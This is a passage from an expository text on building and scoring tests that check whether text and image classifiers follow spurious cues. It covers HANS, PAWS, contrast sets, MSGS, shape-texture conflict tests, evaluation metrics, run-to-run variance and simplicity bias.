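BERT's accuracy over all of HANS works out to 55%, which would look like guessing if the researchers hadn't broken the results down by category. BERT got none of the examples that swapped subject and object right, although earlier work had shown that it could tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blamed the training data more than the model.

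Crowd workers also found HANS hard. They averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded the 105 out of 200 who failed simple control questions, while three linguists got 97% right. The workers did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes, unlike the models', had little to do with the shortcut.

In every HANS pair, the second sentence reuses the words of the first, so the test set has no pairs without the word-overlap cue. A classifier that answered "entailment" to any short, simple sentence about doctors and actors would therefore get the same scores as one that followed word overlap. Adding pairs with little overlap would distinguish the two classifiers.

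Researchers can also keep a sentence's grammatical template but make the sentence meaningless. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes a language model that answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech. The paper attributes such answers to a learned link between sentence structure and subject area. Both questions contain "Paris", however, so this example alone can't show whether the structure or the name prompted the answer.

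### Swapping words

Templates produce stilted sentences, so for *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) rearranged real sentences from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Quora. The task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. In about 1,000 pairs in the Quora Question Pairs training set, both sentences contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those pairs are paraphrases, so word overlap is a good cue there.

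A program first tagged each word in a sentence with its part of speech and marked the names of people, places and organisations. It used the sequence of tags as a template and refilled it with the sentence's own words. A place name could only go where there had been a place name before, so "Flights from New York to Florida" could become "Flights from Florida to New York". A language model scored the results, and the program kept a new sentence only if it was nearly as fluent as the original. About 3% of candidates passed this test. People then corrected or rejected each new sentence without seeing its source, and five raters judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. The researchers kept the pairs on which at least four raters agreed.

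Swapping words usually changes the meaning. In the Wikipedia material, 88% of the swapped pairs were not paraphrases, so a classifier could have done well by always answering "no". To balance the labels, Zhang and colleagues also translated sentences into German and back, which tends to change the word order but keep the meaning. Raters judged 95% of the resulting pairs to be paraphrases. The finished collection has 108,463 pairs. Paraphrases make up 44% of the main Wikipedia set but 31% of the Quora set, because the translation programs handled Quora questions badly.

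BERT, trained on the original Quora pairs, scored 90.5% on Quora's own test but 33.5% on the PAWS version, little better than the roughly 31% a classifier would get by calling every pair a paraphrase. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's PAWS score to 85.0% and left its Quora score at 90.5%. A simple model that looks only at single words and two-word sequences went from 29% to 30% on PAWS. BERT could use word order once the training data required it, but the simple model had no way to do so.

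### Editing by hand

HANS and PAWS both start from a suspected cue, but contrast sets don't need one. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to existing test examples so that the correct label changed. In one film review, jokes that had failed "to create any meaningful connection with the audience" now create a deep one. In a dataset of debates, the claim that schoolchildren should wear uniforms becomes a claim that schools should ban uniforms, so an argument against the original claim supports the new one.

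A small edit that changes a text's correct label leaves most of the wording alone, including cues that nobody has noticed. A cue that pointed to the right label before the edit now points to the wrong one. With two labels, a cue that is wrong in a fraction r of the originals is wrong in 1 − r of the edited versions. A classifier that always follows a cue with r = 0.05 therefore scores 95% on the originals and 5% on the edited versions.

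That classifier gives the same answer to both members of every pair, so it gets exactly one of them right. Under Gardner and colleagues' *contrast consistency* measure, a classifier gets credit for a set only if it is right on every example in it. When each set consists of an original and its edit, a classifier that follows only the cue scores 0%, whatever the value of r.

Real models did much better than that. The researchers reported performance drops of up to 25% across ten datasets. For many of the datasets, making about 1,000 examples took roughly one person-week. They recommend that a dataset's creators do the editing, because they know best what it should measure. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the test would then fit that model's particular weaknesses. They note that a contrast set can show that a model's decision rule is wrong, but that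 passing one doesn't prove the rule is right, since nobody can write every relevant edit.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had people revise whole documents to fit a new label while keeping them coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained on the originals failed on the revisions. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) reported that an ordinary classifier's accuracy dropped by 10% to 37% on such human-written revisions.

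### How edits leave traces

Kaushik and colleagues also trained classifiers on the revisions alone, and these failed on the originals. This may be because the revisions reverse the spurious cues. If horror films get mostly bad reviews, for example, then turning each bad review into a good one and each good review into a bad one puts most mentions of horror in good reviews. A classifier trained on the revisions can learn this reversed cue, just as Xiao and colleagues' network did when they trained it on objects with the next class's backgrounds.

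When originals and revisions are combined in equal numbers, the mix rate is one half, and mentions of horror do not help predict the label. Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained on both kinds of text did almost as well on each as classifiers trained only on that kind, and relied less on mentions of genre. But combining the texts cancels only the cues that the revisers left unchanged. If revisers often use the same few words to change a label, those words become new cues.

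PAWS nearly had a cue of this sort. Some of the people correcting swapped sentences accidentally restored the original wording, which created pairs of identical sentences. Zhang and colleagues kept these pairs, which made up about 8% of the training data. Without them, a classifier trained on the swaps would have learned to give identical sentences a low similarity score.

McCoy and colleagues added sentence pairs like those in HANS to BERT's training data. In one version, they included passive sentences only in pairs where the second sentence didn't follow from the first. BERT had previously got every passive pair right when the second sentence did follow, as in "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". Afterwards it got all of them wrong, probably because it had learned to treat a passive sentence as a sign that the second sentence doesn't follow.

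Test builders can detect such effects by including edits that shouldn't change the answer. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) examines automatic measures of text quality by damaging texts in nine ways, including repeating sentences. It also paraphrases the same texts while keeping their claims and logic, to see how much rewriting alone changes the scores. A reversed-cue test can include similar paraphrases. If a classifier loses as much accuracy on these as on edits that change the label, the rewriting itself may be causing the loss.

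### Training on ambiguous sentences

In the tests so far, the training data came from elsewhere, and the builder could only estimate how strongly the cue correlated with the label. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, generated both the training and the test sentences. Their collection, MSGS, has the same basic design as HappyFaces, with two features that are perfectly correlated in training and separated in the test.

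It contains 20 tasks, each of which pairs one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features, such as sentence length or whether the sentence is in title case. In the task below, the core feature is whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, and the cue is the word "the":

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
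| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes |

The test sentences have a different structure from the training sentences, so that a classifier can't succeed by recognising a template. But a classifier might then fail because the structure is unfamiliar. To check for this, Warstadt and colleagues also include aligned sentences with the new structure. If a classifier classifies those correctly but fails on the conflict sentences, the unfamiliar structure doesn't explain the failure.

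The researchers used nine control tasks, one for each feature, to check that a model could learn the feature without a competing cue. They dropped some features at this stage, such as whether a sentence contains antonyms. Only the largest model could learn to detect antonyms, so testing them against a surface cue would have been meaningless for the other models.

The score is the correlation between the classifier's answers and the grammatical labels on the conflict sentences. It is 1 if the classifier always follows the grammar, −1 if it always follows the surface cue and 0 if it favours neither. When both labels are equally common and the classifier is equally accurate on each, the score equals 2c − 1, where c is conflict accuracy, so a conflict accuracy of 75% gives a score of 0.5.

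Warstadt and colleagues tested 13 versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They trained twelve themselves on 1 million to 1 billion words of text, and the thirteenth was the public version, trained on about 30 billion. Models trained on little text could learn the grammatical features in the control tasks, but they followed the surface cue when both were available. Only the public version followed grammar over the surface cue with any regularity. In further runs, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with conflict examples. Models trained on more text generally needed fewer of these to switch to the grammatical rule, so the number needed can be used to compare two models that both fail the basic test.

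Full control over the sentences makes them less realistic, and the generator produces oddities such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because none of the features depends on whether a sentence is plausible.

### Letting a language model write the grid

No template can produce convincing examples of harmful advice or flattery. A language model can write such passages for all four cells. Take a grid in which the core feature is whether advice is harmful or safe, and the cue is whether the wording is casual or formal. The builder can proceed as follows:

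1. Write a definition of each feature that makes clear what counts as either value.
2. List some everyday topics, such as diet or car repair, and use the same ones in every cell, so that the topic doesn't predict the label. Some features need topics with two sides. For medical and non-medical passages, "clearing a blockage" could refer to an artery or a drain.
3. Ask the model for both values at once, for example casual and harmful advice about diet. If it wrote formal advice first and then made it casual, all the casual passages would be revisions, with the traces that revisions leave.
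4. Use a short program for mechanical features, such as capital letters or an inserted string of characters.
5. Have a second model label each feature separately, using only its definition, and discard passages that don't belong in the intended cell.
6. Match the lengths of the passages in the test cells. Even if length went with the label in training, a classifier that follows it will then score about 50%, and nobody will mistake it for one that follows either feature.

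The second model checks only the two features it is asked about. If the first model adds jokes whenever it writes casually, or warnings whenever it writes something harmful, both models may miss the pattern, so a person should read some passages from each cell to look for it. Some grids are also impossible to fill. For example, no passage can avoid all proper nouns and still name a particular city.

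Once all four cells exist, the builder can train a second classifier on the two conflict cells and test it on the aligned ones. If one classifier follows wording and the other follows harmfulness, then the feature a classifier learns depends on how wording and harmfulness were paired in its training data, as well as on the features themselves.

### Letting a program find the cue

A grid tests a cue that someone has already thought of. *UNMASK*, the text-classifier method mentioned earlier, automates the search for cues. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns yes or no for any text. UNMASK then runs every pattern on the data and keeps those that are associated with a particular label in two separate samples. In MNLI, for example, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when a pair contains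 "never".

Such a figure describes the data and doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. The program therefore runs its error comparison on each pattern and drops any that doesn't seem to affect the classifier. For the remaining patterns, one language model (GPT-4o) edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The line of code checks that the pattern is gone, and another model (Qwen3-32B) checks that the meaning is the same. If an edit fails either check, the first model tries again with feedback. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

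Of ten patterns in MNLI, the method confirmed that BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six, including the word overlap and negation cues that researchers had found by hand. BERT used patterns associated with contradiction that RoBERTa did not, although both were trained on the same data. For classifiers of film reviews and similar texts, the method found patterns that correlated with the labels but none that the classifiers used.

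In the editing step, the model by default removes all the suspect patterns in a text together, and each one gets credit for the change in the classifier's answer. Some of the nine patterns may therefore be on the list only because they appear alongside others. It is also hard to remove "never" from a contradiction without removing the contradiction, so the edits that pass the checks may come from unusually easy cases.

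### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

The words "wonderful" and "Spielberg" both correlate with positive film reviews. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, call a word's correlation with a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. "Wonderful" meets this definition but "Spielberg" doesn't, because the name itself isn't praise, even though many of his films got good reviews.

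To estimate this from existing text, they looked for similar sentences that differed by one word. A phrase about Spielberg's direction matched one about Kevin's, and both came from positive sentences, so the name probably made no difference. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched "It's rare to see a movie that", which came from a negative sentence, so "refreshing" seems to be a genuine cue. They could then find conflict examples by sorting the test data, without writing new ones. These include negative sentences that mention Spielberg and positive ones that mention the action star Steven Seagal, whose name usually appears in bad reviews.

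Matt Gardner, who led the work on contrast sets, takes a stricter view with Merrill and other colleagues in *Competency Problems* (2021). They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive film reviews. A competent reader doesn't judge a review by "amazing" alone, because the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and the meaning comes from how words combine.

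In a *competency problem*, no single feature carries any information about the label. If there are two labels, each has a 50% probability given any single word. Four short reviews meet this condition: "good" and "not bad" are positive, and "bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the three words appears in one positive and one negative review, so only the combination of words determines the label.

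Real datasets depart from this ideal because the people who collect them introduce bias. Gardner and colleagues model this bias as a person who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source but discards each negative example containing "amazing" with probability d. Half of the drawn examples with that word are positive, and the person keeps all of them. The other half are negative, and the person keeps a fraction 1 − d of them on average. Positive examples therefore make up about 1/(2 − d) of the kept examples with that word, or 52.6% if d is 0.1.

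Collecting more data the same way leaves the share at 52.6% and makes the bias easier to detect. With 100 occurrences of the word, 52.6% is only half a standard error above 50%. With 10,000, it is more than five standard errors above, enough to be statistically significant even when 28,000 words are tested at once. In SNLI, another collection of inference examples, this kind of test found many more biased words than earlier studies had, including "for", "to" and "near". When the researchers gave a classifier a single word as its entire input, it assigned the word's associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for strongly biased words than for weakly biased ones. One-word inputs are very unlike the training data, so this is only indirect evidence about how the classifier treats whole sentences.

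Jacob Eisenstein replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) that whether a word carries information about the label is a separate question from whether changing the word would change the label. He used a toy grammar to show that neither property implies the other. "Spielberg" is informative, even though replacing it with another name leaves the label unchanged. Removing "not" from the four tiny reviews reverses the label every time, but the word is uninformative. Since almost every word in real data will be correlated with the label, Eisenstein concluded that people need knowledge of the subject to decide which correlations are a threat.

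The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews, but they don't accept it as evidence of understanding. Eisenstein's distinction is more practical for building a reversed-cue test. A builder can collect negative reviews of Spielberg's films, and readers will agree on the labels. Reversing "amazing" requires negation or sarcasm, so a classifier that fails on those reviews may be relying on the word or may just be bad at sarcasm.

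## What should be measured, and which controls are needed?

A tester can compute at least six scores from one set of answers to a reversed-cue test, and the same classifiers can rank differently depending on the score.

| Score | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Conflict accuracy | share of conflict examples labelled by the core feature |
| Cue-following rate | share of conflict examples labelled by the cue |
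| Worst-group accuracy | accuracy in the worst of the four cells |
| Drop | accuracy on aligned examples minus accuracy on conflict examples |
| Flip rate | share of items whose answer changes when only the cue changes |
| Mean log-odds | average, over conflict examples, of ln(probability of the core feature's label ÷ probability of the cue's label) |

Suppose three classifiers take the smile test described earlier, in which every photograph appears once with HAPPY and once with SAD. These results are invented:

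| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY (aligned) | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Not smiling, SAD (aligned) | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Smiling, SAD (conflict) | 70% | 65% | 98% |
| Not smiling, HAPPY (conflict) | 70% | 65% | 50% |
| **Conflict accuracy** | 70% | 65% | 74% |
| **Cue-following rate** | 30% | 35% | 26% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | 70% | 65% | 50% |
| **Drop (points)** | 30 | 0 | 26 |
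| **Flip rate** | 30% | 40% | 26% |
| **Mean log-odds** | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

C has the best conflict accuracy, but it gets half of the unsmiling faces marked HAPPY wrong. Worst-group accuracy reflects this and ranks C last. However, the worst cell need not be a conflict cell. A classifier that answers "happy" to every picture ignores the written word but still has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

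B has the smallest drop because its accuracy is equally low in every condition, but it also changes its answer most often. Half of its changes go towards the printed word and half go away from it, so the print affects B's answers without pulling them towards the word overall. When every photograph appears in both versions, the flip rate is the share of photographs whose answers change towards the word plus the share whose answers change away from it. The drop is the first share minus the second.

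B's cue-following rate of 35% is therefore misleading. With two labels, every error on a conflict example counts as following the cue, whatever caused it. The remedy is to subtract a baseline. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), language models answer multiple-choice questions, with or without an authority's endorsement of a wrong option X. The effect of the cue is

P(answer X with the cue) − P(answer X without the cue).

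The second term is necessary because the models tend to choose options that come early in the list, whether or not a cue is present. If B also mislabels 35% of photographs with no word on them, the word has no effect on its conflict answers.

A ranks last by average log-odds. When A is right, its log-odds average +1, which corresponds to a probability of 73% for the correct label. When it is wrong, they average −3, or about 95% for the word's label. The mean is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. This score can reveal a growing preference for the cue before any answers change, but a few very confident errors can dominate it. Doubling all of a classifier's log-odds also doubles the score without changing any answers. Averages of probability changes don't show which way the probabilities moved if they ignore the sign. *Belief-Sim* (2026) averages the absolute change when a shortcut feature disappears,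 whereas *UNMASK* keeps the sign.

Flip rates need a baseline too, because some answers change by accident. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gave eleven language models short decision problems, such as whether to interview an applicant, and swapped details that should not matter. About 5% of answers flipped in 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. Swapping names flipped 2.2% of answers, fewer than the control edits did. Swapping credentials flipped 5.8% overall but 22.6% in investment advice. Each model should have its own baseline, because the three steadiest models flipped on only 1.1% to 1.3% of all swaps, which makes 5% too high for them.

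If an edit changes the core feature instead of the cue, a good classifier should change its answer every time. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) uses pairs of harmful and minimally edited harmless examples. It reports contrast consistency (here, the share of pairs with both answers right) and the share of pairs where the two answers differ. Subtracting the first from the second gives the share of pairs where the model got both answers wrong.

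The most informative report of a test like the smile test gives the accuracy in each of the four cells and the share of flips in each direction. Readers can then calculate every score above except the log-odds.

### Failing to see the smile, or preferring the word?

Suppose two classifiers always follow the word when there is one, but one recognises smiles perfectly and the other has never learned to recognise them. Both get every aligned example right and every conflict example wrong. If they are also equally confident, all six of their scores will be the same, and adding more conflict examples will not distinguish them.

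Photographs without words distinguish the two classifiers, because the first scores about 50% on them and the second scores 100%. A tester can run this *core-alone* control on the trained classifier or, as in the recipe for the smile test, on a new copy trained without words. Testing the trained classifier measures what it can do without the cue, while retraining measures what the same network can learn from these faces. The trained classifier may fail on wordless photographs even though a retrained copy succeeds, because the word was so reliable that the original learned little about faces.

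The *cue-alone* control shows the word with the face blanked out, to catch a classifier that passes only because it cannot read the words.

In the *cue-randomised* control, the tester trains another copy of the network on photographs with randomly chosen words. The words still clutter the picture but carry no information about the label, so this copy's conflict accuracy is a fair estimate of what the network could achieve without a useful spurious cue in training. Finally, people should be able to recognise both the smile and the word in the pictures. If they can't, the network's errors may come from unclear pictures.

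### Varying how reliable the cue is

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, combined most of these controls. They overlaid one of ten textures on each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The *match probability* p is the share of training images whose texture belongs to the object's class, so the mix rate is 1 − p. With ten classes, p = 0.10 makes the texture uninformative.

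They trained probes on seven fixed representations of the images: the raw pixels and the internal activations of six pretrained networks. They then tested the probes on four sets of images. The matched set kept the training correlation, and the conflict set always paired an object with another class's texture. The third set removed the texture, and the fourth nearly erased the object. The averages were:

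| p in training | Matched: accuracy | Conflict: accuracy | Conflict: follows texture | Object alone: accuracy | Texture alone: follows texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% |
| 0.25 | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 66.1% | 23.9% |
| 0.50 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% | 35.8% |
| 0.75 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% | 48.0% |
| 1.00 | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% | 83.7% |

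As the texture became more reliable, accuracy on the matched set rose to 100% while conflict accuracy fell to 11.4%.

With ten classes, an answer can match neither the object nor the texture, so the two conflict columns measure different things. At p = 0.10, the probes got 43.1% of conflict examples wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 4.8% of answers would match the texture by chance. The observed figure was 4.9%, so the probes were bad at recognising objects but weren't following the texture.

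The object-alone column helps explain the low conflict accuracy at p = 1. Even without the texture, the probes recognised only 35.6% of objects, 30 points fewer than at p = 0.10. Adding a conflicting texture lowered accuracy by another 24 points. At p = 0.75, object-alone accuracy was only 3 points lower than at p = 0.10, and adding a conflicting texture lowered it by another 18. Part of the drop from adding a texture is due to clutter, since accuracy fell 9 points even when the texture had been uninformative in training.

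The steep fall between p = 0.75 and p = 1 is less surprising when we measure the texture's reliability in bits. For K equally common classes, Park and colleagues give the information that the texture carries about the label as

log₂K + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1)).

With ten classes, the cue carries 0 bits of information about the label at p = 0.10, about 1.7 at p = 0.75 and 3.3 at p = 1. The information therefore nearly doubles between p = 0.75 and p = 1.

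Ordinary underfitting does not explain the results. Park and colleagues compared two probes on the same pretrained network, one trained at p = 0.50 and the other on degraded images whose texture always matched. The probes had similar matched accuracy (89.4% and 89.1%), but conflict accuracy was 72.5% for the first and 3.7% for the second.

Conflict accuracy depends on how visible the texture is. With the faintest texture tested, it was 70.4% at p = 0.10 and 28.2% at p = 1. With the strongest, it was 52.0% and 7.8%. Accuracy was lower at p = 1 in both cases, but a conflict accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the strength of the cue.

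Because the pretrained networks stayed fixed, these results show how easily a probe can learn a shortcut from their activations, not how the networks learned visual features. Park and colleagues also trained two whole networks from scratch. At p = 0.10, these networks averaged 30.5% accuracy on conflict examples and followed the texture on 6.8% of them. After one further pass through training data in which the texture was highly predictive, they followed it on 82.7% of conflict examples, and after 48 passes they followed it on all of them. A tester should therefore repeat the test after every later stage of training.

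### The dispute over shape and texture

The best-known conflict test, which includes a picture of a cat with elephant skin, has been criticised for lacking several of these controls. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that style transfer carries over traces of shape along with the texture and does not control how strongly each appears. In one picture, elephant skin makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in such pictures, and the participants correctly named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

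The shape-bias score can also mislead, because it is the share of shape answers among only those images where the network gives either the shape's or the texture's label. A network that gives the shape's label for 8% of images and the texture's label for 2% scores 0.8, the same as a network with 80% and 20%, although the first gives neither label for 90% of images. A network's shape bias can even rise while it gets worse at recognising both shape and texture, if its texture answers fall proportionally faster than its shape answers.

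The test also limits answers to preselected classes. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, but "rabbit" is not on the list, the test records "cat". With the full set of labels, standard image networks named the shape in 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, they named the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%.

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. A shape image shows white contours on black, and a texture image consists of rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

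For each image, the score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels, so a correct label ranked second scores 1/2. The network's shape and texture *sensitivities* are its average scores on the shape images and the texture images. An ordinary ResNet-50 had nearly equal sensitivities to shape (0.563) and texture (0.568), although 78% of its shape-or-texture answers on the old test matched the texture. Another ResNet-50, trained to resist small pixel changes designed to fool it, looked strongly shape-biased on the old test, where 74% of its shape-or-texture answers matched the shape. But its shape sensitivity was only 0.429, lower than the ordinary network's.

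REFINED-BIAS fixes the problem with the ratio by measuring what a network can recognise from each cue alone, but it no longer puts the two cues in competition. A network that can use both equally well may still follow the same one whenever they disagree. Kim and colleagues argue that preference is more meaningful once each cue is known to be recognisable, which is a good reason to add single-cue images to a conflict test but a weaker reason to replace it.

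The choice of classes is also open to question. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive classes, training methods meant to increase shape preference no longer did so significantly. They take this as a reason to choose distinctive classes, but it also means the results may not apply to ordinary ones. Their main evidence that the new test works is that its results match what they expected from each training method, and some of those expectations are debatable.

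Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, had already objected that the texture in the old images fills the background as well as the object. Participants in the original experiment also answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture substantially raised the shape scores of 86 networks, which supports the objection about backgrounds.

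Burgert and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

A larger accuracy loss from shuffling than from smoothing may only mean that shuffling destroys more information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, therefore estimated the damage separately. They described each image with simple hand-designed features and calculated the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them. The damage is the fraction by which the change to the images reduced this ratio. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than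 from distorting shape, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion. But Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with a smoother distortion, so matching the damage may not be the only reason for the reversal. Their measure also captures only the information in the hand-designed features, which may differ from what a network uses.

### How many test items?

The 95% margin of error for an accuracy a measured on n independent items is roughly

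±1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

A conflict accuracy of 70% therefore has a margin of 13 points on 50 items and 4 points on 500. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a classifier follows the cue on none of 50 items, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which is better for small samples, runs from 0% to 7%.

Small tests also miss real effects. Basu and Chakraborty write that 50 items per category give them an 80% chance of detecting a flip rate of 10%. Under the exact test they describe, with a 5% baseline, the chance is about 38%. The true flip rate would have to be about 15% for an 80% chance of detection.

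Another bias is that measured worst-group accuracy tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% in all four cells, its lowest measured accuracy will average about 74% with 50 images per cell and about 77% with 200.

These calculations assume that the test items are independent. A thousand sentences from one template give a precise score for that template but little information about other ways of writing the same kind of sentence.

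### How many training runs?

A larger test set does not remove the luck in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. They changed only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. They then tested every copy on HANS, the set of sentence pairs that reuse each other's words:

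| | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS conflict: words | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS conflict: run of words | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS conflict: clause | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |

The ordinary scores are almost identical, so they don't show the differences on HANS. The single BERT in the original HANS experiment got none of the subject–object swaps right, while the best of these 100 copies got two thirds right. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since each figure is based on 1,000 sentence pairs.

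For the word-overlap conflict examples, the standard deviation between runs was 12 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the mean of five runs has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the mean of twenty has one of about 6. If two networks are compared on one run each, their ranking could easily reverse when the comparison is repeated.

Some of the variation between runs is sampling error, because two equally good classifiers make different mistakes on a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this error from real differences in quality, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on an ordinary paraphrase test. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was only 0.21. For the larger model, the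 figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

The variation may also be greater when the training data contain no conflict examples. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training on Waterbirds gives a worst-group accuracy of 64.9 ± 1.5% when 95% of backgrounds match the bird, and 46.4 ± 6.9% when all of them match.

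The mean score across training runs can also be one that hardly any single run gets. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) divides the 100 BERTs into those that use sentence structure fairly successfully and those that mostly match words. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds similar clusters in other tasks and recommends separating the share of successful runs from how well those runs perform.

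In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small networks to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The sum and the largest number were both odd or both even in 90% of the training examples, but in none of the test examples. In one setting, 23 of 30 runs reached 100% on the test at some point during training. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 did, but 15 of those later fell back almost to the shortcut of judging by the largest number. The success rate under that penalty is 70% if a tester counts each run's best result and 20% if the tester counts only lasting success.

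## Why does a classifier follow the cue, and can one predict which cue will win?

When every smiling face carries the word HAPPY, the smile and the word predict the label equally well. Networks still tend to rely on one of them, and often on the same one each time. Researchers have traced this preference to how networks learn and how the training data is arranged. In recent experiments on text, a single number for each feature usually predicts which one the network will use.

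### The simpler feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class had a zero above a car, and every image in the other had a one above a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. A standard network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% of them right.

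They trained four kinds of image network on the joined pictures, then replaced one half at a time with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the photograph had no effect, even on the networks' confidence. Replacing the digit cut their score from 1.0 to 0.5, which is chance, so the networks had learned to use the digit and ignore the vehicle.

Shah and colleagues call this *simplicity bias*, a tendency to rely on the feature that needs the simplest rule. To avoid the circularity of defining "simple" as whatever networks learn, they count the straight cuts a rule needs to separate the classes. If a feature is a single number and all the positive examples lie above zero, the rule needs one cut. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, it needs four. Networks given both kinds of feature used only the one-cut feature, in one case ignoring 249 banded ones.

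In another version, the one-cut feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and every seven-band feature always did. Networks trained on the seven-band features alone learned them perfectly. When the one-cut feature was also present, networks scored about 95% on ordinary test data and about 50% when the researchers randomised that feature. A network may therefore follow a simple cue even when this lowers its accuracy on ordinary test data.

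Counting cuts works as a measure of simplicity for synthetic numerical data. For photographs, it is plausible that a digit is simpler than a truck, but we can't confirm this by counting cuts.

### Little error left to learn from

During training with cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, each example changes the weights in proportion to 1 minus the probability the network gives the correct label. That probability starts at about 0.5. Once the word alone has raised it to 0.99, each picture changes the weights only a fiftieth as much, so the weights that might have picked up the smile hardly move. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*, after finding that common features slow the learning of rarer ones.

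Conflict examples, in which the word points to the wrong label, counteract reliance on the cue. Suppose 5% of the pictures conflict and the network gives the word's label a probability of 0.99 on every picture. The conflict pictures then contribute 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 to the average push, and the aligned ones contribute 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, so most of the remaining push comes from 5% of the data. But a large network can respond to that push by memorising the conflict pictures, without learning what a smile looks like.

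*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let s be the strength of a feature and z* the network's response to a feature at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

which means that strengthening the first feature weakens the final response to the second. The paper proves this inequality for two linked features when the first is stronger, using an approximation that holds for very wide networks.

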